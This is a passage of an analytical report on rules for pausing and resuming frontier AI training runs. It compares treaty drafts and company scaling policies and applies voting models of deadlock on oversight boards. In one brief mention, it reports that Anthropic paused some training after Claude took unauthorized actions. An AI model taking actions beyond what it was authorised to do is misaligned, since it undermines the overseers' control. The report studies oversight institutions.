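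The wording of a motion matters when the rules attach a consequence to its failure. Suppose the company may train only while it holds an authorisation that expires every three months. If a motion to continue then fails, the run stops without anyone having to propose stopping it. If the rules don't specify what happens after a failed vote, whoever interprets them, perhaps the chair or the project's director, effectively chooses the default. Founders can avoid this by writing the default into the rules.

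Someone may also be able to stop a run without any vote, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their own training in 2026. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends letting any staff member who fears an imminent and extreme risk trigger a first halt, and requiring more senior approval for longer halts. Such powers would be most useful in an emergency, when a board might take days to meet. But they help only if whoever holds them wants to stop, and a company that earns money or prestige from finishing the run may not want to.

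The board also needs a rule for restarting training. If managers can lift the halt themselves, a divided board still cannot keep the run stopped. Under the same proposal, technical staff would present a safety case to the board before training resumes, meaning an evidence-based argument that resuming would not pose intolerable risks. If the board must approve the restart by six votes, the halt continues whenever fewer than six members vote to end it, as it would under a renewal rule.

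### A lower threshold for pausing

The simplest remedy seems to be an asymmetric threshold, which requires fewer votes to pause than to resume. If five votes are enough to pause, the chance that training continues falls from 0.52 to 0.27. If four are enough, it falls to 0.10, the same as under a six-vote renewal rule. The two rules are equivalent in a single vote with everyone present, because any four members who could pause the run could also keep a motion to continue from getting six votes.

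A lower threshold for pausing solves the problem for a single vote, but the later vote to resume creates a difficulty. A member who would like a two-month pause may vote against pausing at all because they expect that the pause will never get the six votes needed to end it.

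## What "no decision" means once a training run has begun

Stop rules and renewal rules both leave the timing open. A stop rule lets training continue after a failed vote, but perhaps only to the end of the current run. A renewal rule halts training, but perhaps not for another three months. Suppose the nine-member board deadlocks three months into a nine-month run. Its founders could have written any of these defaults into the rules:

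1. The company finishes the current run, using the computation it had planned, and then waits for a vote.
2. The company finishes the run and goes on to the next one.
3. The company trains until the next scheduled review and then halts.
4. The company halts at once.

If the founders wrote no rule for this case, the company would probably go on to the next run. Under Forethought's plan, for example, the project hires a company to develop AGI, and such a contract would not end after a single run.

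A rule that protects only the current run has to define when the run ends. Developers can extend pre-training or add more reinforcement learning, so the rule would need to cap total FLOP and specify whether post-training counts towards the cap. A rule that halts training at the next review must set a date for that review or tie it to an event, such as the end of pre-training. In this report, a checkpoint is always a saved copy of the model, although some proposals use the word for these reviews.

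### What an interruption costs

The effect of each default depends on how long the deadlock lasts. Suppose the project's chips cost $300 million a month, the next review comes in three months, and the company normally takes three months to prepare a new run. The table shows how far training has gone when the deadlock ends, and the cost of chips that sat idle when they would otherwise have been training.

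| Default | After a two-month deadlock | After a twelve-month deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Finish this run, then wait | 5 months of training done, no idle chips | Run complete, $0.9 billion |
| Finish and start the next run | 5 months of training done, no idle chips | Run complete and next run 3 months in, no idle chips |
| Halt at the next review | 5 months of training done, no idle chips | 6 months of training done, $1.8 billion |
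| Halt at once | 3 months of training done, $0.6 billion | 3 months of training done, $2.7 billion |

If the board is deadlocked for two months, only an immediate halt makes any difference. After a year, the board could have anything from a model a third of the way through training to a finished model with a successor under way.

The idle-chip figures are upper limits, because the project could use the chips for smaller runs or to serve customers. Staff can also do other work. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams after its incidents, and gave pre-training researchers security work.

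Lost training accounts for very little of the cost. If the company saves a checkpoint every four hours, a sudden stop destroys at most four hours of work, worth about $1.7 million in the example. An orderly halt destroys almost none, because engineers can save a last checkpoint first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the technical process of pausing a single run as "uncomplicated", although the need for permissions would lengthen it.

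During a long pause, the checkpoint also goes out of date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. Let *f* be the fraction of the run already complete and *t* the length of the pause in years. Finishing the old run takes *1 − f* of the original computation, while a new run that reaches the same ability takes *3⁻ᵗ*. Starting again therefore takes less computation once *3⁻ᵗ* is less than *1 − f*. This happens after about four and a half months for a run that is one-third complete, and after a year for one that is two-thirds complete.

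The calculation assumes that research continues during the pause and that engineers cannot apply the new methods to the old checkpoint, though they could probably apply some of them. If the calculation is roughly right, a company coming out of a long pause will often prefer starting a new run to resuming the old one. The founders should then check that new and resumed runs each have the default they intended, since the company may be able to choose which to request.

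A halt can also cover only part of the training. Mills and Sabin reported that Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Most reinforcement learning later resumed, but some environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them by hand or improved the monitoring tools. For those environments, the default was a halt. OpenAI planned to pause for two weeks, after which training would presumably resume unless somebody extended the pause.

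### A joint project in which one member has a majority

In the main text of Forethought's plan, the philosopher William MacAskill names three kinds of major decision: the project's alignment targets (the values and behaviour that developers try to give the AI), the release of model weights, and deployment. Each needs both of the plan's two-thirds majorities. Most other decisions need only a simple majority of the weighted vote, and the United States holds 52% of it.

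An appendix turns the plan into a draft treaty with a longer list of major decisions, including choosing the company, excluding a would-be member, enforcing the project's agreements and amending the treaty. Neither list includes starting, continuing or halting a training run. On the plainest reading, halting a run is an ordinary decision that the United States can make alone. The lists are not exhaustive, though, so a member could argue that it is a major one.

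The nine-member board's deadlock could not occur under that rule, because the United States always has a majority. "No decision" would mean that the US government had not acted, perhaps because its officials disagreed. Training would then continue even if all eight other founding members wanted to stop, since together they hold only 15% of the votes. MacAskill gives the United States this much control so that it will be willing to join and the project can decide quickly. But he also wants a joint project because it could stop and start development, and in practice only the US government would hold that power.

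The appendix may give the United States even more control. Vote shares follow shares of equity, and companies may buy equity but not votes. Suppose companies bought all of the 23% reserved for new investors and nobody else received the votes attached to it. The United States would then hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The main text also requires six founding members to agree to a major decision, but the appendix drops that condition. On this reading, the United States could pass major decisions alone, and making it a major decision to halt a run would not help the other members.

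The main text offers another way to stop a run. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill includes the switches in case the United States tries to seize the project after it has built AGI. The plan does not specify whether one government could use a switch alone or several would have to act together. If one could, any of the nine members could halt a run that the other eight wanted. Using a switch for an ordinary safety pause would also look like an accusation against the United States, so governments would probably hesitate.

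Restarting a run might be harder than stopping it. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founding members, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. If checkpoints were encrypted the same way, a stopped run could resume only if six members agreed, whatever majority the voting rules required. The draft treaty omits both the kill switches and the encryption.

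It does require a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that ties further development to safeguards, which two-thirds of the vote would have to approve. The policy could include conditions for halting a run. If members could not agree on a policy, it is unclear whether the company could train without one. The founders could settle this by barring training until a policy was in place.

The default is different for runs outside the project. Members may not train above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval, so if nobody decides, an outside run cannot start. Approving such a run is not on the list of major decisions either, which suggests that the United States could by itself approve its own companies' runs.

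### Opposite defaults in one treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* comes from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *A Tentative Draft* describes its numbers as best guesses. A new International Superintelligence Agency would apply the treaty's rules, under an Executive Council of 15 states with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's members would elect the other ten states. Most Council decisions would need a simple majority.

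Governments could allow runs below 10²² FLOP without telling the agency. They would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it started, and the run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. However, the agency could extend the 30 days as often as it liked by giving notice, so its staff could turn automatic approval into an open-ended delay. Governments could appeal if they thought the delay excessive.

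This default affects only fairly small runs. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The largest run that could be approved by default would be a thousandth of the size at which Forethought's members would need permission. A default that favours training is easier to defend at that scale, where the drafters expect little danger and an overloaded agency might otherwise hold up harmless work for months.

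Once a reported run had begun, it would continue unless the agency's monitoring found worrying abilities or behaviour. The agency could then order a pause that lasted until it judged the run safe to continue. The Council would not have to vote on the order, so a divided Council could not prevent it.

Under the treaty, training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A government that discovered one would have to halt and report it. The run could resume only with the agency's approval, so it would stay halted if the agency didn't act. These rules would presumably apply to any frontier run in progress when the treaty took effect. Such a run would also be hard to finish later, because any further training of a model created before the treaty would count as post-training, which would be capped at 10²³ FLOP.

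The agency's head, the Director-General, could change these limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those present and voting. This would stop one official from rewriting the treaty alone, but without a majority the looser limit would return even if the emergency had not passed.

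The rules for emergencies and for halted runs could conflict. Suppose a company is halfway through an approved run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP when the Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³. The company's government would presumably have to halt the run. A month later the Council splits seven to seven, with one abstention, and the old limit returns. The run is within the limit again, but a halted run needs the agency's approval to resume. The draft does not specify whether that requirement still applies after the emergency limit ends. The agency's staff would probably have to decide, and if they did nothing the run would stay halted.

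The Council could also exempt particular activities, such as safety tests or medical technology, by a two-thirds vote (ten of the 15 members). It could even allow some runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Six members could therefore block an exemption, while it would normally take eight to stop an emergency change from becoming permanent. The ban has no end date, so it would not lapse if the members stopped agreeing about it.

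### Requiring two governments to agree

A later version of the treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drops the 30-day approval. Before any run above 10²² FLOP could begin, an American and a Chinese inspector at the training site would both have to approve it in writing, so the run could not start if either did nothing. Its developers could also use only training methods on an approved list, so a new method would be unavailable until somebody added it.

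The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. Its decisions would need consensus, so a proposed change would fail if either country opposed it. Each could also veto decisions by the coalition's technical body, which replaces the agency.

This makes it harder to start new runs, but it also makes some approved runs harder to stop. The technical body could order a pause in an approved run if monitoring revealed danger, but the veto appears to cover that order too. China could then block a pause in a Chinese run, and the United States could block one in an American run. A government that found a run above the limits would still have to halt it, and since restarting it would need the technical body's approval, either Council member could keep it halted by using the veto.

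Emergency limits would again lapse after 30 days, but now either government could cause this by refusing to extend them. Suppose each Council member independently has a 0.6 chance of wanting to keep a tighter limit. In a 15-member Council with everyone voting, the probability that at least eight want to keep it is 0.79. In a two-member Council, the probability that both do is 0.36. The two governments would not decide independently, and shared alarm would raise the second figure. Still, the later version's protection against new runs comes with weaker protection in an emergency.

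The drafters support the change because they regard the United States and China as the only indispensable parties, and neither is likely to let a Council majority decide its security policy. A small Council could also act faster when its members agreed. Founders who wanted to keep the vetoes could prevent an emergency limit from lapsing by requiring both governments to agree to loosen it.

### Reviews that need a safety case

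Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a different kind of default for an AGI project run by the US government alone. Reviews would take place before and after pre-training, before staff used the model internally, and before they gave it more access to data or computer systems. At each review, technical teams would present a safety case to a board of experts. The model could advance only if a supermajority approved, and without one it would stay at its current stage.

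Between reviews, training would continue without a vote. Pre-training might last months, and if the board became worried partway through, someone would have to order a halt. The technical staff or the president could do so. A staff member who ordered a halt might have to justify it to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat were credible, the matter would reach the board and a senior government official within several more hours.

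Requiring approval at every review makes a halt more likely than a single vote would. Suppose a training run faces four reviews, at least six of the board's nine members must approve each time, and each member has a 0.8 chance of accepting a safety case. The model passes one review with probability 0.91. If members form a new, independent opinion each time, it passes all four with probability 0.70. If their opinions never change, the probability stays at 0.91. Real boards would probably fall somewhere in between.

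A project might also halt because nobody could write a good enough safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them, so pauses will probably be necessary. Critics could reply that a standard nobody can meet amounts to a ban, and that the project would lose its lead while rivals kept training. The proposal acknowledges the pressure from rivals but still favours strict adherence to the standard, because losing control of a powerful AI could be irreversible.

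The rules for ending an emergency halt are less complete. Longer halts need senior approval, so training would seem to resume if that approval isn't given. But resuming requires a safety case and, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, perhaps a supermajority, so the halt might continue. The board would have final authority to extend the halt or resume training, but it might not have enough votes for either. The simplest fix would be to state that training stays halted until the board approves the safety case, and to use senior approval only to check whether the original alarm was justified.

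### What happens under company policies

For now, companies decide when to train under policies they write themselves. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A lack of safeguards therefore meant a halt, although Anthropic itself judged how dangerous its models were.

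Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive saw little sense in making unilateral promises while competitors pressed ahead. The company has since argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development should proceed. The procedures include no rule for what happens if the two disagree, and they do not require training to halt if a report is late. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an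 oversight body, usually learn of the decision afterwards.

Both must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other developers. If they do not agree, the company presumably cannot go ahead, though it is unclear whether a run already in progress would stop. In other cases, training continues by default. Under the policy, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but its leaders would decide.

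Those leaders have sometimes chosen to slow down. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 though no commitment required it, and in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it was delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for a slower pace, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Executives can therefore pause a run without being required to, but this is weak evidence about what a divided board that needs six votes would do.

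Other companies' policies are also vague about halting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores predate the 2026 revisions and measure what companies have written rather than what they do.

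Vague wording also makes a policy harder to enforce. California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises only to consider halting when its safeguards fall short could keep its promise and continue training, while continuing would clearly break a promise to halt.

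### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, adds outside scrutiny to these company policies. It covers independent audits and protections against AI systems accessing computers they were not meant to reach (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

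An audit may persuade a company to stop a run, but unless the company's own rules require a halt after a bad audit, training continues while its managers decide how to respond. The White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. If it did, the government would need to specify what happens to a run while a company disputes an auditor's findings.

The Straits Times reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. If that board voted on training runs, it could split five to five, so it would need a default even under simple majority rule.

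### The defaults compared

| Document | Trigger | Votes or approval needed | Default if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | A run inside the project | Probably a simple majority to halt it; the US has 52% | Training continues |
| Forethought | A member's run above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project | Project approval, probably by simple majority | The run cannot start |
| If Anyone Builds It | A reported run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | No vote; agency staff can refuse or delay it | The run may start after 30 days |
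| If Anyone Builds It | Discovery of a run above the limits | Agency approval to resume | The run stays halted |
| If Anyone Builds It | An emergency change to the limits | Majority of Council members present and voting to keep it | The change lapses after 30 days |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | A new run above 10²² FLOP | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | The run cannot start |
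| The same agreement | An emergency change to the limits | Consent of both the US and China to keep it | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A review between stages | Board supermajority to advance | The model stays at its current stage |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A halt ordered by staff | Possibly a board supermajority to resume | Unclear, but probably stays halted |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Safeguards too weak for a dangerous model | The company's own judgement | No training |
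| Anthropic, 2026 policy | A regular risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and trust | Training usually continues |
| White House Accord | An audit | Voluntary action by the company | Training continues unless the company's own rules stop it |

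## When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

A member might vote against a two-month pause because the board may never lift it. If a decision stays in force until enough members change it, every vote settles both what happens now and what will happen if the next vote fails. Economists call this default an endogenous status quo, because the members' own decisions produce it. *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining* (Eraslan, Evdokimov and Zapal, 2022) surveys the theory, in which members choose a policy in every period and the previous period's outcome applies again if they cannot agree.

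For American pensions and whaling catch limits, each decision becomes the default for the next one, as it did for Oregon's school levies under the safety net. A fixed default, such as the shutdown that follows when an American agency's funding bill fails, does not depend on earlier decisions.

A joint AI project would probably have an endogenous status quo unless its founders chose otherwise, because a training run or a pause would continue until the board had enough votes to end it.

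### Members whose wishes change

The formal theory began with a 1996 model by the political economist David Baron. In it, legislators repeatedly choose a point on a single scale, such as a level of spending. A randomly chosen member makes each proposal and a simple majority decides. Baron showed that in the long run policy settles at the median member's favourite point. For the board's computing budget, that would be $5 billion, whatever the budget was at the start. Later models had members divide a sum of money instead, and in one of these Anastassios Kalandrakis found an equilibrium in which every proposer eventually takes the whole sum.

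In those models, members' preferences stay the same, and policy changes because different people get to make proposals. But the preferences of governments overseeing AI would change, for example after an accident or a rival's breakthrough. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models changing preferences when the last agreement remains the default. In the model, members disagree more often than they would under a fixed default, and under some conditions they never agree.

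Their motivating example is public spending. In a recession, conservatives and liberals may both want the government to spend more. But conservatives expect liberals to block any cuts once the economy recovers, so they may oppose the increase. In a boom, liberals may oppose cuts they currently favour, because conservatives could block an increase in the next recession.

### The model step by step

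Dziuda and Loeper (2011), a working paper with the same title, begins with two players and two options, L and R. Let L be a pause and R be training, and let the players be two governments, A and B, that must agree to change anything. Each meeting has the same steps:

1. The meeting opens with a default, either training or a pause.
2. Events determine how much each government currently prefers training to a pause.
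3. Both governments vote. If they vote for the same option, it takes effect, and if they split, the default stays.
4. Whatever takes effect determines both governments' payoffs until the next meeting, when it becomes the default.

Let *θ* be a government's current preference for training. It receives *θ* if training goes ahead and *−θ* if there is a pause, so a government with a negative *θ* wants a pause. A payoff one meeting later is worth *δ* times as much as a payoff now, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. Let *V(R)* be the total payoff the government expects from the next meeting onwards if that meeting opens with training as the default, and *V(L)* the same total if it opens with a pause.

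Each government votes as though its vote will decide the matter. It therefore votes for training if

*θ + δV(R) > −θ + δV(L)*.

Rearranging gives *θ > c*, where

*c = (δ/2)(V(L) − V(R))*.

The number *c* is the government's cutoff. Under a fixed default, today's decision would not affect the next meeting, so the cutoff would be zero and governments would vote for what they currently want. Under an endogenous status quo, the cutoff is usually not zero, and its distance from zero is the voting bias. A government with a cutoff of −2 votes to pause training only when *θ* is below −2, so when *θ* is between −2 and zero, it votes to continue even though it would currently prefer a pause.

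### Why only expected disagreement matters

The cutoff depends on how the default affects the next meeting. If the two governments vote the same way, their choice takes effect whatever the default was, so the default matters only when they split. In that case, a default of pause rather than training changes the government's payoff by *−2θ* at that meeting and remains the default for the meeting after.

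Let *P* be the probability that the governments split at the next meeting, and *m* the government's average *θ* on the occasions when they do. The 2011 equation for the cutoff then reduces to

*c = δP(c − m)*, or *c = −m × δP/(1 − δP)*.

The fraction *δP/(1 − δP)* is the expected number of future meetings, discounted by *δ*, that today's default will survive because of split votes. With *δ* at 0.95, it is about 0.5 when the governments split a third of the time, 2 when they split 70% of the time and 9 when they split 95%.

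The formula does not include a government's average preference over all meetings. If A and B both usually favour training, but A favours it more, then whenever they disagree, A wants to train and B wants to pause, so B will be biased towards a pause. Under unanimity, a government that is generally enthusiastic about AI could become the main obstacle to restarting a run just because its partner is more enthusiastic.

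### Refusing a pause that a government wants

Suppose A's average preference when the two governments split is *m = 1*, they split at 70% of meetings, and *δ* is 0.95. A's cutoff is then about −2. After a serious incident during a run, both governments want a pause for now, with *θ = −1* for A. Pausing until the next meeting would be worth 2 to A, the difference between a payoff of 1 and a payoff of −1. But it would also make the pause the default. A expects that default to last for about two discounted meetings at which it would rather be training, and it would lose 2 at each. The expected loss of 4 exceeds the gain of 2, so A votes to continue, and the run goes on even though both governments want to stop it for now.

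B has the same problem in reverse. Once a pause is in force and the fault is repaired, B may want training to resume. But if it agrees, it will need A's vote to stop the next run, so it may keep the pause in place.

The whaling moratorium would give A some reason for its fear. Some of the moratorium's supporters did not intend it to be permanent, but it is still in force after more than four decades. A company that decides alone does not have this problem, because the managers who stop a run can also restart it.

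### How large the bias can be

Dziuda and Loeper solved a case in which events push both governments' preferences up or down by the same amount. This common shock is drawn anew at every meeting from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A's average preference for training is 1 and B's is 0.01, so both favour training on average, though B only barely does. *δ* is 0.95.

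The governments' preferences conflict at 34% of meetings, when the shock is between −1 and −0.01 and A wants to train while B wants to pause. Dziuda and Loeper report cutoffs of about −1.25 for A and 0.8 for B, so the governments' votes conflict at 77% of meetings. Both governments want a pause when the shock is below −1, which happens at 16% of meetings, but with those cutoffs they would both vote for one at about 1% of meetings.

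The effect in this example appears to be even larger than reported. The reported cutoffs do not quite satisfy the paper's equation, and repeating the calculation until the numbers stop changing gives cutoffs of about −3.4 for A and 1.1 for B. With these cutoffs, votes conflict at 86% of meetings, and A practically never agrees to a pause.

The bias builds up because each government responds to the other's bias. Dziuda and Loeper (2010), an earlier draft, shows this by working backwards from a final meeting. At that meeting there is no future default to protect, so both governments vote for what they want. At the meeting before, each shifts its vote slightly to protect the default it prefers in case they split at the last one. Those shifts make splits more likely, which gives each government more reason to shift its vote at the meeting before that. The table applies this method to the solved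 case.

| Meetings left, including this one | A's cutoff | B's cutoff | Chance that votes conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 43% |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.24 | 49% |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 58% |
| 10 | −0.95 | 0.62 | 70% |
| No end | −3.4 | 1.1 | 86% |

A board set up to supervise one nine-month run, with reviews every three months, would be near the top of this table. A permanent board would be near the bottom, at least if its members expected to keep disagreeing about the same question.

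### Complete gridlock

If governments care enough about the future, the feedback may keep growing. Dziuda and Loeper proved that when two members' preferences are far enough apart, their cutoffs grow without limit as *δ*, the weight they place on the future, approaches 1. The members then vote against each other at every meeting, whatever has happened, and the default never changes.

Gridlock happens because a more patient A is more biased, which makes splits more common and defaults last longer, and this gives B more reason to be biased. Patience alone would not cause gridlock. If B's cutoff stayed fixed, the governments would still agree at some meetings, so any default would eventually lose its influence and A's cutoff would stay finite however patient A was.

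The members' preferences need not be very far apart. Suppose A leans towards training by *μ* and B leans towards a pause by the same amount, with the common normal shock as before. Their cutoffs are then the same size, *c*, and they split whenever the shock is within *b = μ + c* of zero. When *δ* is practically 1, the equation for the cutoff becomes

*μ = b × (probability that the shock is more than b from zero)*.

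The right-hand side never exceeds about 0.34. If *μ* is larger than that, no finite cutoff solves the equation and the governments reach complete gridlock. This happens with *μ* at 0.35, even though the governments want the same thing at 73% of meetings. Dziuda and Loeper give a more cautious condition that holds for any symmetric shock: gridlock is certain once each member leans at least one standard deviation away from neutral.

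Real governments discount the future somewhat, so complete gridlock is a limiting case. But *δ* applies to the interval between meetings, so for a board that meets monthly, a value of 0.95 means that a payoff a year away is worth only 54% of the same payoff today. A government that expected to stay on the board for many years would probably have a higher *δ* than that, and a larger bias.

### The nine-member board

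The two-government model extends to larger boards if members always rank in the same order, from keenest on a pause to keenest on training. If the nine-member board is numbered 1 to 9 in that order, a motion to pause needs member 6's vote to reach the six-vote threshold, and a motion to train needs member 4's. If both members want to leave the default, at least six members do, and if either wants to keep it, it stays. Member 4 therefore behaves like government B, and member 6 like government A.

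Suppose that member 5 is neutral on average, that each member leans a tenth of a standard deviation further towards training than the one before, and that *δ* is 0.95. The table shows how often the pivotal members' preferences conflict and how often their votes do.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Pivotal members | Preferences conflict | Votes conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 only | Never | Never |
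| 6 | 4 and 6 | 8% | 9% |
| 7 | 3 and 7 | 16% | 19% |
| 8 | 2 and 8 | 24% | 34% |
| 9 | 1 and 9 | 31% | Almost always |

The bias hardly matters at six votes, because these members are very similar, but it dominates under unanimity. Members 1 and 9 are just far enough apart that almost nothing limits the feedback, which causes the jump at the end of the table.

With seven or eight votes needed, the equation has a second solution in which votes almost always conflict. Members who expect constant deadlock defend the default so strongly that they cause the deadlock. Dziuda and Loeper concentrate on the least biased solution, which leaves the pivotal members better off and is the one reached by working backwards from a final meeting. A board with a history of mistrust might still end up in the deadlocked one.

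Dziuda and Loeper identify three reasons why a higher threshold adds inertia, and the move from seven votes to eight shows the size of each. With seven votes needed, the pivotal members are 3 and 7, who split at 19% of meetings. With eight, they are members 2 and 8, who lean further apart, so the figure would rise to 27% even if the pivotal members' bias stayed the same. Members further from the centre are also more biased under any given rule, because they have more at stake when the board is stuck, and this raises the figure to 29%. Finally, members 2 and 8 split more often, so each default lasts longer and every member's bias grows, which brings the figure to 34%. Under a fixed default, only the wider gap between the pivotal members would matter, and the chance of a split would rise from 16% to 24%.

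With a simple majority, the bias disappears. Member 5 can change the default at any meeting, in either direction, so it has no reason to care which default the board inherits, and it votes for what it currently wants. The other members' votes may differ, but they do not affect the result.

A simple majority removes the bias only if one member is pivotal for the whole decision. Dziuda and Loeper point out that a second chamber, a president's veto or a constitutional court can create a second pivotal player even when each body votes by simple majority. The two separate majorities that Forethought's plan requires for major decisions would have the same effect. On ordinary decisions under that plan, the United States would be the only pivotal member and would have no reason to vote strategically. The two-government model directly describes a council on which the United States and China must both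 agree, if its decisions stay in force until both change them.

These results assume that every change needs the same number of votes. If a pause needs fewer votes, members' incentives change, and pauses can even become rarer.

### Shocks that last

The basic model draws new preferences at every meeting, so an accident in March has no effect on what governments want in April. In real committees, disagreements tend to persist. *The Dynamic (In)efficiency of Monetary Policy by Committee* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2005) examines the voting records of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee from June 1997 to January 2005. It estimates that a meeting with at least one dissent was followed by another about 80% of the time, while a unanimous meeting was followed by another about half the time.

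In Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 draft, the current situation continues to the next meeting with probability *π*, which members know, and otherwise everything is redrawn. Each member's cutoff is then *(1 − π)* times a number that is the same in every situation. The bias is therefore one-fifth as large for a problem with *π* at 0.9 as for one with *π* at 0.5.

Governments on an AI board would therefore find it easier to agree on a pause over a lasting danger than over a fault that engineers expect to fix in a few weeks. A government that wants a pause because of a lasting danger expects to want it for some time, so the risk of being stuck with it matters less. The fear of not being able to restart matters most for a short precautionary pause, even though that seems the smallest thing to ask for.

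But if long-lasting situations become more common in general, very patient members become more biased in every situation, because future disagreements are more likely to last a long time.

The model also assumes that decisions do not change later preferences. But a pause may give staff time to repair the safeguards that worried B. B would then be more likely to vote for a restart, so the probability of a split would fall and A would have less to fear from agreeing to the pause.

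### More options and side payments

A board usually has more than two options. It could pause only the riskiest part of training, or set an end date for the pause. Allowing only two options keeps the mathematics manageable, but the main result does not seem to depend on that limit. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's 2005 draft has a two-person committee that can choose any interest rate within a range. The chair proposes a rate, and if the other member rejects it, the previous rate stays in place. In some periods the two agree on the best rate, and in others the chair wants a higher one.

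Suppose both members want 3% today, but there is a 50% chance that at the next and final meeting the chair will want 4% and the other member 2%. With *δ* at 0.5, the chair's best choice today is 3.2%, because a higher default will help the chair if they disagree next time. The other member's best choice is 2.8%. If the current rate is between those figures, it stays there, although both would prefer 3%. If the current rate is 4%, the chair proposes a cut only to 3.2%. A wider choice of options therefore lets the committee move part of the way, but not to the rate both members want.

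Side payments would weaken the result more. In the earlier example, A rejected a pause because it would gain 2 now but lose 4 later. B could win A's vote with a payment worth slightly more than A's net loss of 2, perhaps in chips or a larger share of the project's profits. B would gain from both the pause and the new default, so it might well be willing to offer this.

A promise by B to vote for a restart once the fault was fixed would be less useful, because B would have no reason to keep its word after the pause had become the default, and A would know this. Payments also give members a motive to hold out for more. Dziuda and Loeper left payments out of their model, noting that they can help good policies pass but also tempt members to concentrate the benefits on themselves and spread the cost. Governments trade favours, as Japan's use of foreign aid in the whaling commission showed, so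 the bias on a real board would probably be smaller than the model implies where members had something to offer each other.

### Laboratory committees with a veto player

Economists have tested related models in the laboratory, where they can control the default. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, ran an experiment with 96 students at the University of California, San Diego. In each round, committees of three divided 60 tokens, worth $2. One member of each committee had a veto. Every member wrote a proposal, and a computer picked one at random for a vote. The proposal passed if the veto player and at least one other member supported it. If it failed, the previous round's division applied again. If it failed in the first round, the committee used a division the computer had chosen at random.

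After each round, a die roll determined whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 0.75 in half of the sessions and 0.5 in the others. A member who expects more rounds should care more about the default, so this probability serves as *δ*.

In Nunnari's theory, members sometimes refuse money now to protect their position later. Suppose the default gives the veto player 20 tokens, one of the others 40 and the third nothing. The third player would gain immediately from any offer. But a division that gives the veto player more also strengthens that player in every later round, so the third player should hold out for a larger share. In the equilibrium that Nunnari analysed, the third player accepts no less than 20 tokens when the probability of another round is 0.75, and no less than 10 when it is 0.5. A faced the same trade-off over the pause, between today's payoff and tomorrow's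 default.

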